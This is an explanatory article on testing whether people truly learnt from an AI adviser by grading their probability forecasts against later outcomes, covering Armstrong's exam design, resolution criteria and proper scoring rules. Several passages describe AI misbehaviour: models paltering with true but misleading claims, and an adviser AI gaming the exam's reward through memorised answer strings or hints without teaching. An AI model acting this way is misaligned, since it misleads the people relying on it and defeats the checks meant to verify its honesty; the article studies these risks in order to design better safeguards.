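# Grading human understanding by predictions that later outcomes settle

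## An exam in which nobody holds the answers

An outcome-graded exam tests understanding with questions that nobody can answer yet. The person taking it, the *examinee*, makes a *forecast* by stating a probability for each possible answer, such as 70% that a new drug will beat a placebo in a trial or 20% that a program will fail its tests. Once the trial is over or somebody has run the program, the forecast is graded against the result, so no examiner needs an answer key beforehand.

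The method matters most when the examinee has learnt the subject from an AI whose knowledge no human can check. The *adviser* is whoever explains the subject before the exam, whether AI or human. The exam is meant to show whether the examinee has learnt something true from the adviser, without anyone having to verify the explanation.

### True statements that fail to inform

Checking the adviser's statements one by one would not be enough, because a true statement can still leave the listener with a false belief or no belief at all. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described both failures in *True understanding comes from passing exams*, a February 2017 post. An AI might truthfully report that a strategy will lower the incidence of cancer, but omit that this is because everyone will be dead. Or it might report that certain ratios of proteins will rise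 with the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit, which would be useless to a layman and little better for an expert.

Armstrong invented these examples, but researchers have since observed both problems in practice. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied *paltering*, the use of literally true statements to mislead. Their example is an assistant that praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the high risks. They found that training language models on human approval made paltering more frequent and more harmful.

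Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In one experiment the researchers told the model to argue for the theory using only accurate and truthful arguments. A second AI with web access checked the model's claims and rated 5.9% of them false. Belief in the theories rose by about 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though the same kind of check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The false claims may account for part of the rise, but people can still end up further from the truth after hearing mostly accurate claims.

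The clearest case of a truth that nobody can take in is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20, 2026, having found it with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, it consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The organisation that develops Lean ran the check and said a day later that it had full confidence in the proof. The theorem is true, then, but no human can digest the code, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in it.

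A readable account helps only if it explains the same thing that the computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion, as a paper and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. But someone who has worked through the paper has studied a different argument from the one the computer checked.

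### Armstrong's exam

Armstrong proposed giving the listener an exam. He granted that exams don't capture all of understanding, but he thought passing them was a necessary part of it. He questioned what a person's better understanding would consist of if they couldn't answer any new questions.

He had first sketched the idea, in an earlier post, as a relay. One AI must get certain facts across to another, and a human is the only channel between them. The weakness is that a channel need not understand what passes through it. If the receiving AI could question the human at length, it could reconstruct the message and answer everything by itself. Armstrong therefore had the human give the answer, and kept the receiving AI away from the human altogether. Its job shrank to rewording questions, so "translator" is a fair name for it. The exam runs as follows:

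1. The adviser and the translator start from the same prior, a probability distribution P over the subject. The designers fix a very large set of N yes/no questions about it, in exact technical terms.
2. The adviser receives new evidence and updates P to a posterior distribution, P′. It then talks with the examinee and tries to convey P′.
3. A random draw picks one question out of the N.
4. The translator, which still has only P, puts the question into words that a human is likely to understand.
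5. The examinee answers yes or no. If the answer is correct, both AIs receive a reward.

Each detail blocks a way for the adviser to earn the reward without teaching anything. The draw comes late because an adviser that knew the question in advance could hand over the answer. The set is large because with a short list the adviser could have the examinee memorise yes-or-no answers without understanding them. Suppose an examinee has memorised the answers to a fraction m of the questions and guesses the rest. The chance of a correct answer is m + (1 − m)/2, or 1/2 + m/2. Memorising a thousand answers out of a billion raises it from 50% to 50.00005%. With a set that large, Armstrong argued, a human who answers well more plausibly has a way of working out the answers, which is a sort of understanding. Since the examinee faces only one question, the set can be far larger than any exam a person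 could sit through.

If the answer to 99% of the questions were "no", the adviser would have another shortcut, which is to tell the examinee to always say no instead of teaching them. To prevent this, Armstrong proposes adding the negation of every question to the set. For example, the set would include both "Will the ratio rise?" and "Will the ratio fail to rise?" Whatever happens, "no" is right for exactly one of them, so someone who always says no scores half.

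A translator that knows the answer, and gains when the examinee gets it right, can hint at it through its choice of words. For this reason the translator never receives the new evidence, and it cannot see or hear the examinee, so it cannot learn the answer that way either. But if P already put a question at 95%, the translator could still word it to suggest "yes", and the examinee would succeed with no help from the adviser. The designers therefore choose questions that are close to 50-50 under P, so that the translator has no likely answer to hint at. This also makes old knowledge almost no help to the examinee. If the safeguards hold, a success rate above one half has to come from what the adviser added.

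As a last safeguard, Armstrong made the exam a surprise that occurs with a small probability ε, because an exam after every conversation would be cumbersome. If ε is one in a thousand, the examinee can freely use 999 out of 1,000 conversations. The adviser cannot tell which conversations an exam will follow, and so has a reason to teach properly in all of them.

### Cheats that remain, and questions that miss the point

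A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* suggested a way round these rules. The adviser could compress its advice into a short string and have the examinee memorise it with a memory palace, a technique that ties items to imagined places. Armstrong replied that the translator has no access to the examinee and so could not read the string. But the translator does not need to read it, because it can turn the technical question into "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color", which the examinee will answer correctly without any understanding.

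Armstrong conceded that this could work if the examinee was able and willing to cooperate. He called the trick brittle because both AIs must know the exact sequence of objects, and he thought extra uncertainty between them might make it fail. He left open whether memorised data would outperform something like real understanding across a billion questions. Another commenter raised the same worry more generally, objecting that a compressed table of answers is still a table. The reply was that this table has to run on a human mind, and that understanding helps people run such things. That is plausible for most subjects, but it is a claim about human memory, and the exam's rules don't enforce it.

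A commenter also doubted that enough suitable questions exist. They must be easy to generate mechanically and unintelligible as they stand, but possible to translate into terms people understand. The commenter could think only of examples like whether the 2,356th parameter of some dynamical system will exceed 21.783 at a given time. A human could not form a view on that question however it was reworded.

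The most serious objection applies even if everything works as intended. If a structured method picks questions that cover the adviser's whole model evenly, most of them will concern differences between P and P′ that no human cares about. An examinee could get these trivial questions wrong despite understanding the one change that matters, or get them right and still miss that the cure for cancer kills the patient. Armstrong answered that this was "indeed an issue" and that he was thinking about it.

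A follow-up comment suggested using a third AI to write the questions. It would earn a reward when the translator rates a question near 50%, when the adviser can answer it from P′, and when the examinee gets it wrong. The comment added that this was probably not quite right, since the questions should be hard but not impossible. Such a reward also favours obscure details, because examinees find them difficult. It doesn't account for importance, so a human still has to decide which questions are worth asking.

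### Who supplies the correct answer

Both AIs earn their reward when the examinee answers correctly, so the exam needs a standard of correctness. Armstrong allowed that standard to be either the facts or the adviser's own estimate of them. If it is the adviser's estimate, the adviser could teach a simple fiction, mark the exam by the same fiction and collect full reward.

The usual alternative is an examiner, who must be trusted to know the subject better than the adviser does. That trust is becoming harder to justify at the frontier of research. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists in each area. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. When the team marked the answers of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra against these solutions, several appeared to be wrong. The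 specialists rechecked their own work and found subtle errors in it. In every case the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A student who had learnt the material from the model and sat the same exam would have lost marks for correct answers under the original key. The specialists could at least recheck their calculations, but there is no specialist to ask about a proof of 17 million lines.

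An exam can also have good reason to use the AI's model openly as its answer key. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that had taught itself to play far better than any human, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and solved new ones built on the same ideas. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

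| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each stage had only 12 to 16 puzzles per player, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to one puzzle. AlphaZero's moves are a reasonable answer key because its record of winning games shows that it is strong at chess. In a field without such a record, the same procedure would measure agreement with the AI, and an examinee who adopted the AI's mistakes would score higher than one who noticed them.

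Marking predictions by their outcomes avoids both problems. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how this can work. An automated system stores the prediction, waits for the event, reads the true value from a source fixed in advance, and computes a mark with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's real probability gives the best expected mark. The paper considers an AI's predictions, but the same procedure can mark a person's just as well. A question's *resolution* is the moment it receives its answer in this way, and its *resolution criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, for which observation counts as which answer.

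This answer key also requires some trust. Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the question be fully specified and that nobody be able to manipulate the system that checks the answer. The source has to record the event accurately, and the forecast should not change what it predicts. These conditions concern wording, record-keeping and security, so people can check them without understanding the subject of the exam, just as a clerk can confirm that a price closed above 50 dollars without knowing why. Outcomes are therefore preferable when the adviser knows more than any available examiner. The drawback is that forecasts can't be marked until they resolve. The time between a forecast and its resolution is called the *horizon*, and it varies greatly with the kind of event.

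### Programs, experiments and public events

Predictions about what a program will do can be settled soonest, because running the program gives the answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted which of two classes an AI would assign to a time series, a task researchers call forward simulation. The AI's actual decision settles each prediction at once. The study treats success at this task as a minimal requirement for understanding the AI. The answers again come from an AI, but here it is the thing under study rather than an authority on something else. In the chess puzzles, the answer to "what is the best move?" relies on AlphaZero's judgement, whereas running the program would settle beyond dispute which move AlphaZero will choose.

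When outcomes arrive quickly, it is also easy to measure how much the adviser contributes to people's success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability that people predict the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus the probability that they do so without it. If 80% of predictions are right with the explanation and 75% without it, its usefulness is five percentage points.

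Experiments take longer, and somebody has to carry them out. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. A forecast on this question can be graded only if doctors test the treatment and the criteria say beforehand what "work" means, such as a certain drop in deaths within a year.

Public events happen whether or not anyone is holding an exam. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a company's share price in three months' time. An adviser might explain the company's business to an examinee, who then gives a 70% probability that the price will close above 50 dollars on a given date. When that date comes, a quick look at the exchange's published closing price settles the question. The examinee should keep the forecast private until then, because investors who read and trust it may buy the shares and push the price up.

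## Writing questions that later events will answer

Most explanations are harder to check than a share price. Suppose an adviser says that a hypothetical new asthma drug prevents attacks by blocking a protein that inflames the airways (mechanism A). Most specialists think that it relaxes the muscles around the airways instead (mechanism B). A large trial is under way, and the examinee will forecast its results. First, somebody has to turn "the drug works by mechanism A" into questions that the trial can answer.

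### The clairvoyance test

The *clairvoyance test* is one way to check the wording of a question. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) defines it as asking whether a clairvoyant could give the value of an uncertain quantity as a single number, without asking for clarification. The question "Does the drug work by mechanism A?" fails this test. Even a clairvoyant who could see into every patient's lungs would have to ask how much of the benefit must come from A, and what to answer if another mechanism also contributes.

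The forecasting platform Metaculus also uses the test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, although the 1978 manual is older than his forecasting tournaments. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that does not easily pass. Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, and whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. Neither is quite the same as decline, since another country could take first place in GDP just by growing faster. Somebody still has to judge how well the narrow questions represent the broad one.

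Some old predictions cannot be graded because they were worded too vaguely. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but the forecasters did not specify how accurate a weather forecast had to be to count as reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to grade because it gives a number and a date.

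A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be hard to mark, because the people marking it have to rely on records. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1967 forecast that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The wording is clear, but the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which had figures only for people aged 15 and over.

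### Criteria, sources and dates

The resolution criteria therefore have to cover the records as well as the event. For the asthma drug, one finished question might look like this:

- **Question:** Will the drug prevent a larger share of attacks in patients with high levels of the protein than in other patients?
- **Yes if:** the percentage reduction in yearly attacks, compared with placebo, is at least 20 points larger in patients who started the trial with a protein level above 30 units. Otherwise the answer is No.
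- **Source:** the results on the public trial register or, failing that, the first journal article to report them.
- **Forecasts close:** January 31, 2028, a month before the trial's staff learn which patients received the drug.
- **Deadline for results:** December 31, 2028.
- **Void if:** the trial stops early, neither source reports both groups by the deadline, or the drug does not beat placebo.

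If the drug cuts attacks by 45% in the high-protein group and by 20% in the others, the difference is 25 percentage points and the answer is Yes.

Metaculus recommends using reliable, regularly published data to settle questions, with a fallback source in case publication stops. It also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle.

The headline needs to be written as carefully as the resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check that the headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a debt market on the exchange Kalshi where many traders lost money because of such a mismatch. In the asthma example, an examinee who read only the headline might expect a difference of five points to count as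 Yes.

The closing date has to come before anyone could learn the answer. When an event has a fixed date, Metaculus advises closing the question just before it. When the date is unknown, as with a rocket launch, the criteria can exclude forecasts made after some point before the launch. This is acceptable only if the timing is unrelated to the outcome.

Some questions never get a usable answer, and Metaculus doesn't score them. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them or rested on a false assumption. The asthma question is deliberately written to become void if the drug fails, because A and B both describe how a working drug works. Metaculus likewise annuls conditional questions if the condition isn't met.

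Void outcomes can also distort a grade. Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only as Yes or void. "Will doctors discover that the drug harms the liver?" has this flaw if the writer voids it whenever the evidence is inconclusive. An examinee could then put 99% on Yes without risking a bad score. The writer can prevent this by stating that the answer is No unless a named register records such a finding by the deadline.

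### What a dispute does to a grade

In 2025 traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or was not a matching set. Trading on the question exceeded $200 million. Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and the result was "No". Many traders protested that the process was subjective and too few people controlled it. A co-founder of UMA rejected claims of manipulation.

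Suppose two examinees both foresee exactly what Zelensky will wear. One considers it a suit and forecasts 90% for Yes, while the other doesn't and forecasts 10%. The *Brier score*, a common mark for forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. After the "No" ruling, the first examinee scores 0.81 and the second 0.01, only because they interpret the word "suit" differently.

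A bet made in 2016 had a similar problem. The question was whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product, such as meat grown from cells, for under $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter. An exam should name its arbiter before the forecasts close, so that nobody can choose an arbiter based on how that person is likely to rule.

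Disputes are rare and hard to anticipate. Wen and colleagues counted 558 disputed events among about 140,000 on Polymarket, or 0.4%. They gave four language models the rules of disputed and undisputed events in equal numbers, and the best model classified 57% correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that disputes come mainly from unexpected developments and conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. That may go too far, since the suit dispute depended on a single word and the models may have missed such problems.

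### Choosing questions that separate rival explanations

A clearly worded question can still fail to test the explanation. The table gives three questions about the asthma trial, which compares a placebo, a single dose and a double dose. The probabilities are invented, and those for the last two questions are conditional on the drug beating placebo, since both questions are void if it doesn't.

| Question | Probability of Yes under A | Probability of Yes under B | Gap |
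|---|---|---|---|
| Main result: will patients on the drug have fewer attacks than patients on placebo? | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Subgroup: will the reduction be at least 20 points larger in patients with high protein levels? | 85% | 15% | 70 points |
| Dose response: will the double dose reduce attacks by at least 10 points more than the single dose? | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

The main result matters most to patients, but a question about it is useless for this exam. Smaller trials have already suggested that the drug works, so anyone who has read about them can give it an 80% chance of success without having heard of either mechanism.

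The subgroup question separates the explanations best. If the drug works by blocking the protein, it can't do much for patients who have little of that protein. If it works by relaxing muscles, the protein level should hardly matter, and the 15% allows for a difference that arises by chance. The dose question separates them less well. Under A, the single dose already blocks nearly all the protein, so doubling it should add little. Under B, a double dose should relax the muscles further, but they might already be fully relaxed at the single dose, so B doesn't support a firm prediction.

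Bayes' rule shows how much each answer would reveal about the mechanism. Suppose someone initially considers A and B equally likely. A Yes on the subgroup question raises the probability of A to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15), which is 85%, and a No lowers it to 15%. On the dose question, a No raises the probability of A to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40), about 64%, and a Yes lowers it to 33%. Either answer to the question about the main result leaves it at 50%.

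The same gaps separate the examinees. On the subgroup question, someone who understood and believed the adviser will say about 85%, a believer in B about 15%, and someone with no opinion 50%. The first examinee will probably get the best mark if the adviser is right, but will probably do worse than someone who never had the lesson if the adviser is wrong. An exam made up of questions like the one about the main result could not expose a false explanation this way.

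All this depends on estimating honestly how probable each answer is under the rival theory, B. Suppose that patients with high protein levels also have the most severe asthma, and that severe cases benefit more from any drug. A Yes might then have a 60% probability under B, and the gap between the theories would shrink from 70 points to 25. The question writer should therefore ask someone who believes in B for B's probabilities, and record them before the results arrive. The rival also has to be a theory that people seriously hold, because an examinee who does better than a theory nobody holds has shown very little.

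Some questions give even a well-taught examinee no advantage. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, want questions on which better research and judgement consistently lead to better forecasts. They give two examples that fail: the roll of a fair die, and the future price of Apple shares, because nobody should expect to beat an efficient market systematically. So although a share-price question is easy to settle, it is a poor test of whether someone understands a company. Very easy questions fail too. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster can collect correct answers with predictions like "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion".

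### Writing questions in bulk

An exam needs many questions, and writing them by hand is slow. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch automated the job with language models that search the web. One model reads a news article or a company forecast and proposes rough questions. Another adds precise resolution criteria. Other models rate each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could settle it, and the system keeps only questions with the top rating on all three. It drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 source texts and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates.

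Professional forecasters reviewed 149 of these. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or flawed. When the answers were due, an expert checked a random 100 by hand and found three that should be void. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. The researchers estimate from this that about 3.9% of all their questions were void, against about 8% on Metaculus. The comparison probably favors the machine's questions because they ran for three months at most, while many on Metaculus run for years, which leaves more time for something to make them void.

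*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), describes a system that wrote about 745,000 questions from news articles and kept about 52,000, or 7%. The first check eliminated 60%, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Over 40% of the questions selected after that contained the answer in their own text, and the system had to rewrite or discard them. The events had already happened, which suits training language models on events they have not yet learnt about. Human examinees may have read the news, so their questions must be about future events.

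Neither system checks whether a question distinguishes between two explanations. For an exam, a model or a specialist would also need to estimate the probability of Yes under each explanation and discard questions for which the two estimates are close. As in Armstrong's exam, the adviser must not know in advance which questions the examinee will face.

### Settling questions in bulk

Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question to check answers by hand. Their automated resolver uses three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and adds Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 when the three disagree. On the 100 questions that the expert checked, the resolver reversed two answers and gave answers to two questions that should have been voided. The researchers estimated the overall error rate at 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

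The two reversed answers alone would give an examinee who had put 100% on every true answer a Brier score of about 0.02 instead of 0. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5 (0.149) and GPT-5 Mini (0.155) in the same work. Such errors do less damage when examinees answer the same questions, since all of them are graded against the same faulty key. But a reversed answer still penalizes a confident examinee more than a cautious one.

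The resolver also voided only five of the 1,499 questions, although the estimated rate of 3.9% implies that about 58 should have been void. It had particular trouble establishing that something had *not* happened. One question concerned whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini models got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. The list is in a database that they struggled to search.

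In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three older language models on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose answers were already known. Each model received the same search results. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Letting the models debate first reduced accuracy to about 76%, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models argued for confidently. When all three agreed independently and with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, but they did so on only 47% of the questions. Kota proposes sending the rest to people.

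Accuracy was lower than in Bosse and colleagues' work, probably because of both the weaker models and the questions. Bosse and colleagues had already removed any question that looked hard for a machine to settle, whereas Kalshi had not written its questions with these models in mind.

### The bias towards questions that are easy to settle

Removing the hard cases makes the answer key more accurate but also changes what the exam covers. In Kota's test, the weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions and 91.3% of election questions, but on only 58% of company questions and 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions. An exam that kept only the questions on which the machines confidently agreed would therefore have a larger share of sports and election questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' measured forecasting ability depends on which questions they face.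 The study collected about 10,000 questions from forecasting platforms and kept only 392 as useful tests.

The date of grading can introduce a different bias. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so anyone who saw the question in a set already settled by 2025 could deduce that the answer was No. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way.

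The same thing can happen to a human exam by accident. Suppose the exam includes 20 questions on whether regulators will approve various drugs by 2030, and the examiners want grades in 2028. By then regulators have approved four of the drugs, and the other 16 questions remain open. If the examiners grade only those four questions, an examinee who gave every drug a 100% chance of approval gets a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions that can be settled by the grading date whichever way they turn out. The examiners should ask about approval by 2028, or wait until 2030 to grade.

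Questions drawn from news reports have a related fault, since journalists mostly write about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues mention one on whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had already happened. Simple statistical classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes/no questions in the dataset it came from. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions before the events, and the answers leaned the other way, with 70.6% resolving as No. Questions on whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as No, so an examinee could do well on them just by knowing that large institutions are slow.

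In the asthma trial, the organisers will certainly publish the main result but may never report the subgroups. Keeping only the exam questions sure to be answered would remove the best question, which is about the subgroups, and leave the useless one about the main result. It would be better to ask the organisers, before the trial ends, to commit to publishing the subgroup figures.

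## Scoring probabilities so that honesty pays

Suppose the organisers of the asthma trial publish the subgroup figures, and the answer to the subgroup question is Yes. One examinee had understood the adviser's account of mechanism A and thought Yes very likely. Another had understood almost none of it and leaned only slightly towards Yes. If the exam had asked for a plain yes or no, both would have received the same mark.

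Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, use a vocabulary question to illustrate how scoring a single choice hides partial knowledge. Students must pick which of five words is closest in meaning to "whelp". A student may have ruled out three of the words but be unsure whether the answer is "puppy", which is correct, or "duck". Choosing "duck" scores zero, as if the student knew nothing, while choosing "puppy" scores full marks, as if the student knew the word. If the student can instead put 60% on "puppy" and 40% on "duck", the answer shows the partial knowledge.

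Forecasts add another reason to ask for probabilities, because some outcomes remain uncertain even to a person who understands the subject completely. In the invented figures for the asthma trial, someone who rightly believes in mechanism A still gives the subgroup question a 15% chance of resolving No, so a single wrong "yes" from that person is bad luck. But examinees can state any probability, so the marking has to make the honest one their best choice.

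### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a mark. Let r be the probability of Yes that the examinee reports, and let L(r, 1) and L(r, 0) be the penalties if the answer turns out to be Yes or No. An examinee who really believes that Yes has probability p expects a penalty of

p × L(r, 1) + (1 − p) × L(r, 0).

The rule is *proper* if reporting r = p minimizes this expected penalty for every p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report makes the expected penalty larger. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines strict propriety in the same way, but with points to gain instead of penalties.

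For the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − r)² after a Yes and r² after a No. The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The examinee cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the event's uncertainty. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Marking by the plain distance between forecast and outcome encourages extreme forecasts, although it looks just as fair. Under this rule, a forecast of 70% loses 30 points if the outcome is Yes. An examinee who believes the probability is p and forecasts r has an expected penalty of p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which equals p + (1 − 2p)r. This is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is always at r = 0 or r = 1. The table shows the effect on an examinee who believes 70%.

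| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For an examinee who believes an event is 70% likely, the expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.21 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Under the distance rule, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% still has one of 0.30. Examinees who understood the distance rule would answer 0% or 100% to everything, and the exam would again be a yes-or-no test. Poizner and colleagues make the same point about any mark that rises in proportion to the probability given to the correct answer.

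The table also shows a weakness of the Brier score. An examinee who believes 70% but reports 80% worsens their expected score by only 0.01, so they lose little by exaggerating or hedging slightly.

### Confident mistakes under three rules

Many rules are strictly proper. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, list the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules as the most commonly used. If q is the probability the examinee gave to what happened, the logarithmic mark is ln q and the spherical mark is q / √(q² + (1 − q)²). Higher marks are better under both rules, so the next table converts them to penalties for comparison with the Brier score, using −ln q for the logarithmic rule and 1 minus the mark for the spherical rule.

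| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

An examinee who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% scores almost the same under the Brier and spherical rules, but the logarithmic rule adds 2.3 to the penalty, as much as the whole penalty for giving it 10%. If the examinee gave it 0%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and no number of good answers can make up for it.

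Such severity is defensible, since a person who calls something impossible should never see it happen. But the answer key can be wrong, and under the logarithmic rule a few reversed answers in the key could ruin the grade of someone who was confident and right. Exams that use this rule therefore cap the penalty. Poizner and colleagues marked their tests with the formula 1 + log₁₀ q, cut off at low probabilities.

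The choice of scoring rule can also change which forecaster scores better. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, for which one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. The Brier score favours the 51% forecast, because its error is 19 points rather than 20. The logarithmic rule also favours the 51% forecast, but the spherical rule favours the 90% forecast, with an expected mark of 0.73 against 0.71. The two errors are nearly the same size, and there is no mathematical basis for deciding which is worse. The Brier score is a sensible choice for most exams, because it has an upper limit and can be split into parts that are useful to the examiner.

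### Calibration and discrimination

An examinee can get a poor Brier score without misunderstanding the subject. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews several ways of separating the causes. The one most common in psychology comes from Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts. It sorts an examinee's forecasts into groups by stated probability and writes the average Brier score as

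uncertainty + calibration penalty − discrimination credit.

The uncertainty is d(1 − d), where d is the share of all questions that came out Yes. The calibration penalty is the squared gap between the probability stated in a group and the group's share of Yes answers, averaged over all forecasts. The discrimination credit is the squared gap between the group's share of Yes answers and d, averaged the same way.

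Take three invented examinees who answer the same 20 questions, of which ten come out Yes. The uncertainty is 0.25 for all of them.

| Forecasts | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% on ten questions (seven come out Yes) and 20% on ten (three come out Yes) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 60% on all ten that come out Yes and 40% on all ten that don't | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

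If the exam is meant to test whether the adviser's explanation got across, the examinee who says 60% for every Yes and 40% for every No has done best of the three. That person is badly calibrated but can tell the two outcomes apart, and only needs to learn to give more extreme probabilities. The examinee who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has shown no understanding. Yates calls the ability to tell occasions apart the core of forecasting skill, and complains that research focuses more on calibration.

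Because of the uncertainty term, comparing the Brier scores of people who answered different questions can be misleading. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who estimate the probability that patients have a disease. The first, with a Brier score of 0.13, looks better than the second, with 0.23. But only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, so forecasting 10% for everyone would have scored 0.09. Among the second diagnostician's patients, 45% had it, so forecasting 45% for everyone would have scored about 0.25. Only the second diagnostician did better than the constant forecast. Bo and colleagues note that a sports forecast earns the same score for a match between the best and worst teams in a league as for one between equals, although the match between equals is much harder to predict. Examinees should therefore answer the same questions, or examiners should measure each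 of them against a baseline forecast for the questions they answered.

Yates also ran a forecasting study and found that people tended to say 50% when they felt they knew little about an event. But how much they thought they knew had very little to do with how good their forecasts were. An examinee who has learnt something from the adviser but doesn't feel confident may also say 50%, which would hide what they learnt.

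### Probability marking in ordinary exams

Teachers have experimented with these rules for decades on questions with known answers. Poizner and colleagues trace probability marking in tests to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1965 and to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. These early proposals assumed that students could learn to use the system. Poizner and colleagues checked this with 32 psychology students, who read four pages of instructions and then correctly answered an average of 7.6 out of 8 questions about the method.

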